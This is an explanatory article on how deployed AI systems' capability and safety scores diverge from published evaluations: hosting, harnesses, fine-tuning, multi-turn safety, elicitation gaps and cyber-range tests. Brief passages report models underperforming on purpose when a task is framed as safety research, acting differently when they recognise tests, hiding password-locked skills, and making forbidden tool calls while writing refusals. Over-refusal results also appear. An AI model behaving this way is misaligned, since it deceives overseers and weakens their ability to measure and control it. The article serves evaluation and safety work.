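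Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). If a share r of a deployer's tasks goes to the weaker model, and the stronger and weaker models would solve shares a and b of those tasks, the deployer's score falls by r(a − b) on average. Suppose a is 70% and b is 50%. A shop with 1% of its tasks rerouted loses 0.2 points, while a security company with 60% rerouted loses 12 points.

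The main losers are therefore people who do legitimate work in the restricted fields, such as security testers and biologists. Others can lose too, because some ordinary programming resembles hacking. When Vals AI sent Fable 5.1's refused requests to older models, the attempts that succeeded with this help added about 6 points to the score on Terminal-Bench, a general test of command-line work. So the safeguards must have stopped the model at least once in about 6% or more of the attempts. Terminal-Bench may contain more security tasks than a typical firm's work does.

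Long jobs are more likely than short ones to trigger the safeguard. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering it, a job of 200 requests has an 18% chance of doing so at least once. A rerouted answer is usually more useful than a refusal, but unless the provider labels the switch, the deployer may not notice it and may blame the stronger model for the weaker one's mistakes. Testers who want to measure dangerous capabilities often turn such safeguards off, so their scores don't reflect the performance lost to refusals and rerouting.

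### The same weights on different hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so a deployer can often choose among a dozen hosts. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at high effort on AIME 2025, a maths competition with 30 questions. The model scored 93.3% at several hosts, 86.7% at Groq, 83.3% at Amazon and 80.0% at Microsoft Azure. Microsoft traced its lower score to old serving software that ignored the effort setting and always ran the model at medium effort.

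Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond scores of five open models across hosts and found differences for every model. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or unfinished answers, so many of the faults had nothing to do with the quality of the model's reasoning. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. A deployer willing to retry for longer would do better than those scores suggest, but one with customers waiting might not.

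Limits on output length are especially harmful to reasoning models, which may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. A model that hits the limit before then gives no answer, even if it was about to reach the right one. Gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA Diamond questions, and several hosts set lower limits. Three hosts also cut answers off below the limits they advertised.

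A faulty chat template is harder to notice. The template is the text format that separates the user's message from the model's reply and from any instructions. Developers train a chat model on one format, and a host that uses an outdated or incorrect one gives the model unfamiliar input. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving out the template consistently lowered the maths scores of models trained to follow instructions.

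Hosts can also save money by storing the weights less precisely, which is called quantisation. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 at 4 bits. Rounding the weights to fewer possible values can reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the method. In 2024, Eldar Kurtic and colleagues tested several formats on Llama 3.1 models and found that one 8-bit format lost essentially no accuracy, while another lost 1% to 3%. Deployers therefore can't tell much about the likely loss from the word "quantised" on a price list.

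Hosting problems affected newer models more. When Epoch AI ran its comparison, the recently released GLM-4.6 did noticeably worse across hosts than the more established Qwen3. Hosts usually fix such bugs over time, so a deployer that adopts an open model in its first week may get a lower score than one that waits a month.

A model's score can differ even between its developer's own services. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most software uses. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 31% comes from a manual run on the ChatGPT website, because requests through the programming interface kept timing out. A firm that relied on that interface could have lost answers that a ChatGPT subscriber would have received. But the route doesn't always matter. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath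 Tier 4* reports that the earlier GPT-5 Pro solved six problems through each route. Only four of the problems were the same, but that kind of variation is expected between two runs of any model.

### Rounding, batches and hardware

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the calculations can affect the result. On a machine that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the same chip can change its order when it processes a different number of customers' requests together (a batch). Most of these differences are harmless, but when two candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, a tiny change can decide which is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

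Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this effect in 2025. It sent the same prompt to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, with the randomness setting at zero, and got 80 different answers. When it changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. This variation means one run doesn't reliably predict the next, but it should average out over many tasks and doesn't give deployers a lower average score than evaluators.

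Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small models, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, 20 times each using different random seeds. A seed is the starting number that determines a model's random choices. Scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds. Much of this variation arose because the tests were short, since one question on the 30-question AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

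They also ran the same models on five computer clusters, and AIME scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. The study attributes this to the hardware, but some of it is probably chance. These models' scores have a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs, so the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would differ by about 4 points even on identical machines. Hardware may well explain the rest. A deployer shouldn't assume that a large model would vary nearly as much on a test of 500 questions.

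### Infrastructure settings for agents

An agent's score can also depend on the computer that runs its commands. Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs each task in a container, an isolated environment subject to the resource limits mentioned earlier. In early 2026, Anthropic tested one Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's specification. The model scored about 6 points higher with no limits than under that setting.

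Part of the gain came from fewer crashes. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts under the strictest setting and 0.5% without limits. But with up to three times the specified resources, scores changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that point, scores rose faster than errors fell, because the agent could succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. The resource limits therefore partly determine whether the benchmark measures the ability to find efficient solutions or to use brute force.

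Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the evaluators document and match their settings. A firm that runs many agents on a small server may score several points lower and blame the model.

### Faults and silent updates

A provider's service can also change after a deployer has tested it. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three overlapping faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers for several weeks. The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests in early August and 16% in the worst hour at the end of the month. The second, a configuration error, occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the third, two parts of the system rounded probabilities differently, and a hidden bug in the chip's software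 sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

The first fault affected users unequally. A user whose request had gone to the wrong servers was likely to have later requests sent there too. During that period, about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had at least one message misrouted. The rate was much lower for customers who reached the model through Amazon or Google. An average over all customers would have hidden most of the damage. Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand and attributed the degradation to the faults alone.

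Providers sometimes deliberately replace a model without changing the name that customers use. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. Critics of an early draft, which tested only primes, argued that the drop didn't show a loss of ability, because neither version had really worked out the answers and the model had just changed its usual guess. A deployer that depended on the old behaviour was affected either way. Many providers now offer dated versions, which protect deployers from deliberate replacements until the provider retires the version, but not from serving faults.

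### What a deployer can detect

Some of these differences are obvious from documents or a few cheap requests, and others can escape a large test.

| Difference | How a deployer can check |
|---|---|
| Unreleased or restricted model | Compare the tested model's exact name with the provider's price list |
| Different version under the same name | Request a dated version and repeat a published test |
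| Request sent to a weaker model | Log any model name or safeguard notice returned with each answer |
| Low context or output limit | Send a long document, and look for unfinished answers |
| Ignored effort setting | Compare the tokens used at low and high effort |
| Wrong template or reduced precision | Compare the host's answers with those from a trusted copy of the weights |
| Temporary fault | Repeat a fixed set of tasks on a schedule |

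A deployer can compare a hosted model with a trusted copy without access to the host's servers. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a statistical test that compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, using about ten answers per prompt. In 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 produced answers with a different distribution from Meta's original weights. The answers could differ without being worse, so a deployer would still have to check accuracy. Finding the cause is harder. Epoch AI notes that methods for detecting the level of quantisation require a correct local copy, knowledge of the host's software and control over settings such as the seed, which not every host allows.

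Only the developer of a closed model like Claude or GPT-6 Astra has a trusted copy of it, so customers can only compare the service with its own past results. Small faults are easy to miss this way. Suppose misrouted requests succeed 20 percentage points less often. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points, and if 16% are, it falls by 3.2. One run of 500 tasks with a 60% success rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it would almost certainly miss the first drop and could easily miss the second. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't catch the problems that users were reporting in 2025, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Stray Thai characters in an English answer are obvious to any reader, so a deployer should keep its users' complaints alongside its test scores.

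## Safety scores under a deployer's conditions

Developers also publish scores for behavior, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, tells the truth, avoids social bias or resists pressure to agree with the user. These scores depend on the configuration too. A firm will soon notice if its model stops fixing bugs, but it may not notice that its chatbot has become slightly less safe until someone is harmed.

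An evaluator fixes at least six conditions when measuring behaviour, and a deployer can change all of them:

| Condition | Common choice in a safety test | What a deployer may do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None, or the benchmark's instructions | Write its own |
| Conversation | One message and one reply | Allow conversations of any length |
| Language | English | Serve customers in their own languages |
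| Answer format | Multiple choice | Let the model write freely |
| Tools | None | Connect the model to files, records or payments |
| Filters | Whatever the tested service applies | Add, adjust or lose filters |

A deployer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on its own data.

Many safety results are failure rates, where lower is better, so the shortfall formula needs its sign reversed. If F(c) is the failure rate under configuration c, the score is 1 − F(c), and

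shortfall = [1 − F(e)] − [1 − F(d)] = F(d) − F(e).

If a model fails on 2% of requests in the developer's test and 5% in a deployer's product, the shortfall is 3 points. A negative shortfall means the product is safer than the reported score suggests. For rare failures, the ratio of the two failure rates is more informative than the difference. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is a shortfall of only 0.09 points but means ten times as many incidents.

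### Six models in four configurations

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models with and without a harness and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from four sets. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a third set tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The fourth set, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, penalises a model for answering harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones that sound harmful.

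In the direct configuration, the model simply answered the question. With ReAct, it could reason in steps and use a calculator, a notepad and a text search. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first could then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into smaller ones, answered each separately and combined the answers. The table gives each model's direct score and the change in points with each harness:

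| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

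Gemini's scores leave out sycophancy, the hardest of the four tests, so they aren't comparable with the others.

Gringras decided in advance to treat an average change within 2 points as equivalent to no change, and both ReAct and the multi-agent harness stayed within that limit. But these averages combine large changes in opposite directions. The critic made models too cautious on BBQ. When the passage didn't contain the answer, models correctly answered that it was missing 98.6% of the time, up from 96.8%, but when the passage did contain it, their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

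Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but its effect differed widely between models. On the same questions and with the same harness, Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when prompted directly and 32.2% with map-reduce, a drop of 16.8 points. Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

A combined score can also rise while a model becomes less safe in one respect. Map-reduce raised the average on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points, and over-refusal fell. But Llama 4 also refused 83.2% of the harmful requests, down from 94.4%.

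### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Much of the map-reduce loss came from the way the harness handled multiple-choice questions. The calls for the smaller questions almost never included the answer options, and only the final call, which had to choose one, included the original question. Gringras restored the options on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Five models together gave 854 good answers out of 1,000 when asked directly, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 60% of the loss overall, with 91% recovered for Opus 4.6, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The restored text also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped by itself.

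In a separate experiment, Gringras put 220 questions to five models in both formats:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so some of each difference may come from the grading. The format also changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 scored highest in multiple choice, at 57.1%, while Opus 4.6 scored highest in the open-ended format, at 75.0%.

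These differences don't directly explain the map-reduce loss, because models scored higher on the safety tests when they answered freely, whereas map-reduce lowered their scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA. A likelier explanation is that the models answered freely in the middle steps but had to pick from fixed options at the end. A firm whose customers write ordinary questions has no answer options for the process to drop, so it may not suffer this loss. In a small test on 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce harness but only 4 with a harness that was built in LangChain, a popular toolkit, and included the original question in every call.

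Grading alone can create an apparent shortfall. *Safety Under Scaffolding* originally identified refusals by searching for keywords, which would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of its five exploratory findings. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranges from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's instructions. A firm that writes its own grading instructions could therefore measure a 24-point shortfall even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

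Gringras leaves out much of what deployers use. The main harnesses had no web search, document retrieval or long-term memory, and models called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. The study doesn't cover fine-tuned models or long conversations, or test for deception, hidden aims or help with weapons. Opus 4.6 also helped build the test software, although the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points when that model is excluded.

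### Agents with tools

Harnesses built for real work can have much larger effects. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave four GPT models 50 harmful chemistry requests, both without a harness and in five harnesses for scientific research. Each model had three tries at each request, and a single harmful answer counted as a failure. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of plainly worded requests without a harness and on 2%, 4%, 20%, 24% and 72% in the five harnesses, an increase of zero to 70 points.

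In the harness where GPT-5.2 did worst, the shortfall was 46 points for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and zero for GPT-6-Luna. No harness raised GPT-6-Luna's failure rate on plain requests, and two lowered it by 2 points, which is one request out of 50. These results don't show how the models would respond to determined attackers. Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the failures. A model rather than a chemist judged the answers.

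A model can refuse a request in conversation and still carry it out when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on jobs such as moving money or retrieving patient records, using matching requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, the models made unsafe tool calls for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. The requests with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

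The system prompt's effect varied by model. With Gemma 3 27B, safety reminders cut the rate from 25% to 3%. With Mistral 7B, they cut it only from 25% to 23%, and a prompt that encouraged tool use raised it to 49%.

A safety check has to cover a model's tool calls as well as its text. *Mind the GAP* (2026), by Cartagena and Teixeira, describes cases in which a model wrote a refusal while making the forbidden tool call. Safety reminders made this less common, but 219 cases remained across six models, and a firm that read only the text would have counted them all as refusals.

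### Languages and filters

A safety score measured in English may not hold in other languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives a model 1 for refusing a harmful request, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for complying. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.65 in English and 0.53 across English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Since English makes up a quarter of the second figure, the average for the other three languages must be about 0.49. But Grok 4.3 averaged the same across the four languages as in English, and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged slightly higher across the four than in English.

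GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 on this benchmark, but only because filters on the companies' programming interfaces blocked every request before it reached the model. A deployer that uses the same model through a service with different filters can't rely on that score. Open models may come with no filters. *UniSAFE* (2026) reports no sign of working safety filters in any of the open-source image models it covers.

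A deployer that adds its own filter has to decide how strict to make it. A stricter filter blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), loosening the filter made little difference on AdvBench, whose requests the filter rated as very harmful, but models answered substantially more of the harmful requests in XSTest. A deployer that tuned its filter on AdvBench alone could think a lenient setting was safe.

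### Longer conversations

Many tests score only the first reply. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) ran 500 medical conversations with each of eight models. In each conversation, a user with a serious illness says they plan to treat themselves and asks about medication, then asks two fixed follow-up questions with the same aim. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. In 71.6% of conversations, at least one reply contained unsafe guidance.

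If the developer reports failures in first replies and the deployer counts conversations with any failure, the shortfall is 45.2 points. This is partly because three replies offer more chances to fail than one, but second replies were also unsafe more than twice as often as first ones. Among conversations that began safely, Gemini 2.5 Pro went on to give unsafe guidance in 96.2%, the highest share of any model, and Grok 4.3 did so in 24.4%, the lowest. The models had no system prompt, so a health service that gives its model careful instructions might get better results.

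*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) also reports that safety can decline during a long exchange, sometimes even when the user doesn't become more aggressive. Ordinary patients may also get worse answers as a conversation continues. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average answer-quality score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, though this may be because later questions are harder.

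### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the developer's safety score no longer applies to the model the deployer is running. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless, and that most well-meaning developers probably don't realise this. In *SafeTune* (2026), 15 of 16 small models refused less often on safety benchmarks after fine-tuning on subjects such as maths, code, medicine and law.

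The effect isn't universal. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), seven of 14 medical models had fewer violations than their general-purpose counterparts, and the average difference could be due to chance. But a medical model that looks safe on single requests may still do badly in conversation. In the Japanese medical conversations of *JMedEthicBench* (2026), safety scores fell over three turns, and specialised medical models ended with the lowest scores.

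Whether fine-tuning makes a model more harmful can also depend on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model that, after fine-tuning on school maths problems, was less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another. Fraser and colleagues found that even trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup could shift the results. A deployer therefore has to test the exact model it plans to release, preferably on more than one benchmark.

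### Small failure rates in large deployments

The formula for pass@k also gives the chance of at least one failure in n independent requests, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the failure rate. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 50,000 requests is 99.3%, and the average number of failures is five. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of finding no failures. Even if it finds none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or about 150 failures in 50,000 requests.

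Failures may instead be concentrated among certain users. Suppose the model fails on 10% of requests from one user in 1,000, perhaps because of how that person writes, and never fails for anyone else. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. A firm with 500 users who send 100 requests each may have no such user, and would then see no failures.

The cause could also be the fixed template that a firm puts around each customer's message. If one template in 1,000 makes the model fail on 10% of requests, a firm that uses a single template will almost certainly avoid the problem, but a firm that happens to choose the bad template will have thousands of failures.

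| Where failures occur | Chance of at least one in 50,000 requests | Average number if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across requests | 99.3% | 5 |
| With 1 user in 1,000 | 39% | 13 |
| With 1 template in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 |

The average across all firms is five failures in every row, so a firm can't tell from a published average which of these risks it faces. But it can easily test its own template. If the template causes failures 10% of the time, 50 test requests have a 99.5% chance of revealing at least one failure.

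In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate risks too rare to appear in a normal test. They measure how likely each test request is to produce a failure, even if it hasn't produced one yet, and use the riskiest requests to predict how often the riskiest requests in a larger deployment will fail. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests fails 0.1% of the time (10⁻³) and the riskiest of 1,000 fails 1% of the time (10⁻²). Their method assumes that the size of the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests, here by a third. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then fail about 4.6% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%.

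When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast misuse risks for 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn of a serious problem but not to promise a particular failure rate. The method also assumes that the test requests resemble those the deployed model will receive, so a firm with unusual customers would need to collect its own test requests.

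### Whether model tests can show deployed alignment

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that testing a model can't establish whether a deployed system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its users and overseers need. They write the system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the surrounding software and prompts, and C is the context, including the users, the task and any human oversight.

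For example, two medical services might use the same model. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the first service passes on the model's immediate answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model's weights alone gives both services the same score, although the second is more careful.

The effect of S can also depend on M. In 180 test conversations, Vishwarupe and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on three models and rated, from 0 to 2, how well the answers helped users check them. The set meant to make answers easier to check raised Claude Opus 4.7's rating from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. A deployer therefore can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with another.

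A model test can't settle the question, but it can still be useful evidence when the deployer's configuration is similar to the one tested. For Gemini 3 Pro, none of Gringras's three harnesses changed the overall score by more than 2.3 points. The study's results for Opus 4.6 show why a deployer would need to check for such stability before relying on it.

One objection is that firms already monitor their deployed systems through usage data and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks, speed, repeat visits and completed tasks measure whether a system serves the firm's goals. For example, a user who believes a wrong medical answer may well return the next day. The researchers would like firms to keep monitoring, but with shared standards that also cover users' interests.

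This reply is convincing about commercial measures but less so about a firm that records unsafe answers directly. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, where a count of crashes means little without the miles driven, the road conditions and a fair comparison. A firm that logs 20 unsafe answers likewise needs to know how many requests it handled, what kind they were and how many failures it missed.

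Monitoring also finds failures only after they have reached users, but unlike testing before release, it shows how a model behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave differently during testing than after release.

### When the deployed system is safer

A deployer can do better than the reported score by adding a filter suited to its own product. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests, and the deployer's filter blocks 90% of harmful requests before they reach the model. If the filter also blocks 90% of the requests that the model would have answered harmfully, the failure rate falls to 0.2%, a shortfall of −1.8 percentage points.

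A narrow task reduces the number of failures further, because few customers of a hotel-booking assistant ask for anything dangerous. If 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, 50,000 messages include 50 harmful ones, and without the filter the model would answer one of those on average. This benefit comes from the change of tasks, so it isn't part of the shortfall. When harmful messages are this rare, the filter also blocks more harmless messages for each harmful answer it prevents. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, it blocks about 500 of them to prevent an average of 0.9 harmful answers. That could be worthwhile if a harmful answer might kill someone, but not if it would only embarrass the hotel.

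*Bloom* (2025) describes a health-coaching app whose developers wrote filters for a few specific kinds of harm. When a filter flags one of the model's messages, a second prompt rewrites it. The developers ran harmful messages from two test sets through the rewriting step, and the filters then flagged only 1.15% of the results in one set and 0.18% in the other. The true rates of harm may be higher, because the developers checked the rewritten messages with the same filters, which would miss the same kinds of harm both times.

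## Tests for dangerous capabilities

The safety scores in the previous section mostly measure whether a model will help with something harmful. Other tests measure whether it is capable of doing so, such as whether it can break into a company's network or guide a beginner through making a virus. Underestimating these skills is worse than overestimating them. A buyer misled by a high coding score wastes some money, but if a developer tests hacking with a weak harness, measures a 20% success rate and releases the model, an attacker with a better harness, more attempts or newer tools may reach 60%.

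### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the best result someone could get from a model and the result an evaluator measured. In the notation used earlier, with A as the set of configurations available to a particular attacker,

elicitation gap = (highest S(c) for any c in A) − S(e).

A criminal with a stolen copy of the weights has a larger A than a student with a chatbot subscription, so the same test result has a different gap for each. The gap can be negative, because evaluators often test a version without safeguards, and an attacker who can't get that version may do worse than the test result.

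Evaluators began using the phrase in 2023 and 2024, when AI developers were writing their first policies on dangerous models. In December 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements that people can add to a finished model, such as tools, better prompts and harnesses. Most raised benchmark performance more than training with five times the compute would have, and some more than training with twenty times the compute. In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do by themselves, published guidance on elicitation and a small experiment. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised its success on METR's tasks by about 26 percentage points. METR's own improvements to the agent added about 8 more points, but that gain could have been due to chance.

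METR is now best known for its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Starace explains that METR treats these results as lower bounds because proper elicitation can make a very large difference. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and less effort on the others, so the gap between measured and achievable performance may differ between models in the same chart. The lower bounds apply only to METR's tasks, and a model could do worse on messier work.

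Starace also cites scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified of 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Someone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated the share of tasks the model could solve by almost half.

### Approaching the maximum

In these tests, a success is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a failure. If a model breaks into a test network once, that shows it can, provided the evaluators have ruled out leaked answers and faulty grading. If it fails 100 times in a row, its success rate in that configuration is probably below 3%, but the rate could be much higher in another. Evaluators therefore try to get as close as they can to the model's best possible performance.

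One way is to tune the harness. METR's 2024 guidance tells evaluators to read the records of failed attempts and separate real failures from spurious ones, such as refusals or badly formatted commands, which an attacker could probably fix. But evaluators can only fix the problems they notice, and ARC Prize's harness had been in public use for months before OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings.

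Another is to let the model use more tokens. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute allowed models up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If a model stops improving when given more tokens, it may have reached the limit of its ability, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on turns or a timeout can produce the same plateau. The model can also change. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved later in its development, became the first model to solve both of the institute's ranges from start to finish.

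Evaluators also remove safeguards, because otherwise they can't tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Some also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested how well this works by training models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the skill without the password. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which skill they had hidden and had good examples of it. Evaluators can't write such demonstrations for a skill that no human has.

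Specialists can improve results too, since they know what to ask and can recognise a nearly correct answer. In the 3SUM experiment described earlier, the commercially available models succeeded only when they had a specialist's old notes. An evaluator can hire experts, but can't include everything that every expert knows in a test.

A low score on these tests may not show low ability, because a model may perform below its ability if it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could then go undetected. OpenAI has also found that one of its models did less work when a task was framed as safety research.

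### Safety margins

Evaluators can't prove that a test measured the most a model can do, so a developer can add a margin to the measured score. Suppose the developer requires strict security for any model that can solve at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its model solves 35%. A margin of 10 points leaves the model below the threshold at 45%, but a margin of 20 puts it above at 55%. The margin has to cover both the capability that the evaluators missed and the gains from methods people will invent before the next test.

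In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing. It planned to repeat the tests at every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Davidson and colleagues' survey suggests that two ordinary improvements to the finished model could have used up that margin, if they helped as much with dangerous tasks as with benchmarks.

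Past improvements are the only evidence for choosing the size of a margin, and they vary widely. METR's 8 points and the 29-point difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would lead to very different decisions. A large margin also restricts models that would have been harmless. Developers of open-weight models need the largest margins, because people can keep improving a downloaded model for years and nobody can withdraw it. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can test again when a better harness appears and tighten the safeguards.

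Some developers have avoided choosing a number by acting as soon as they can't rule out the danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This rule protects against weak elicitation only if the evaluators are honest about how much they left untried. A team that does a quick test and finds nothing might wrongly think it has ruled out the danger.

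### The Zero Energy cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack by itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the hardest range the institute has built. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute's earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy has none. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit its own way through.

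Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical time and cost of the successful runs:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate on this range is probably at least 78%.

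The test differed from a real attack in several ways, most of which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes in detail. The last column is a judgement about the direction of each effect:

| Condition in the test | Condition in a real attack | Likely effect on the model's success |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Public version has them on | Raises it |
| Automated defences only, with nobody watching | Security staff may notice and respond | Raises it |
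| Extra access to internal systems at the start | An outsider has to get in first | Raises it |
| No internet access | Attacker can look things up and download tools | Lowers it |
| Small network with no cloud systems or real users | Most company networks are larger | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |
| Pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Customers use the released version | Unclear |

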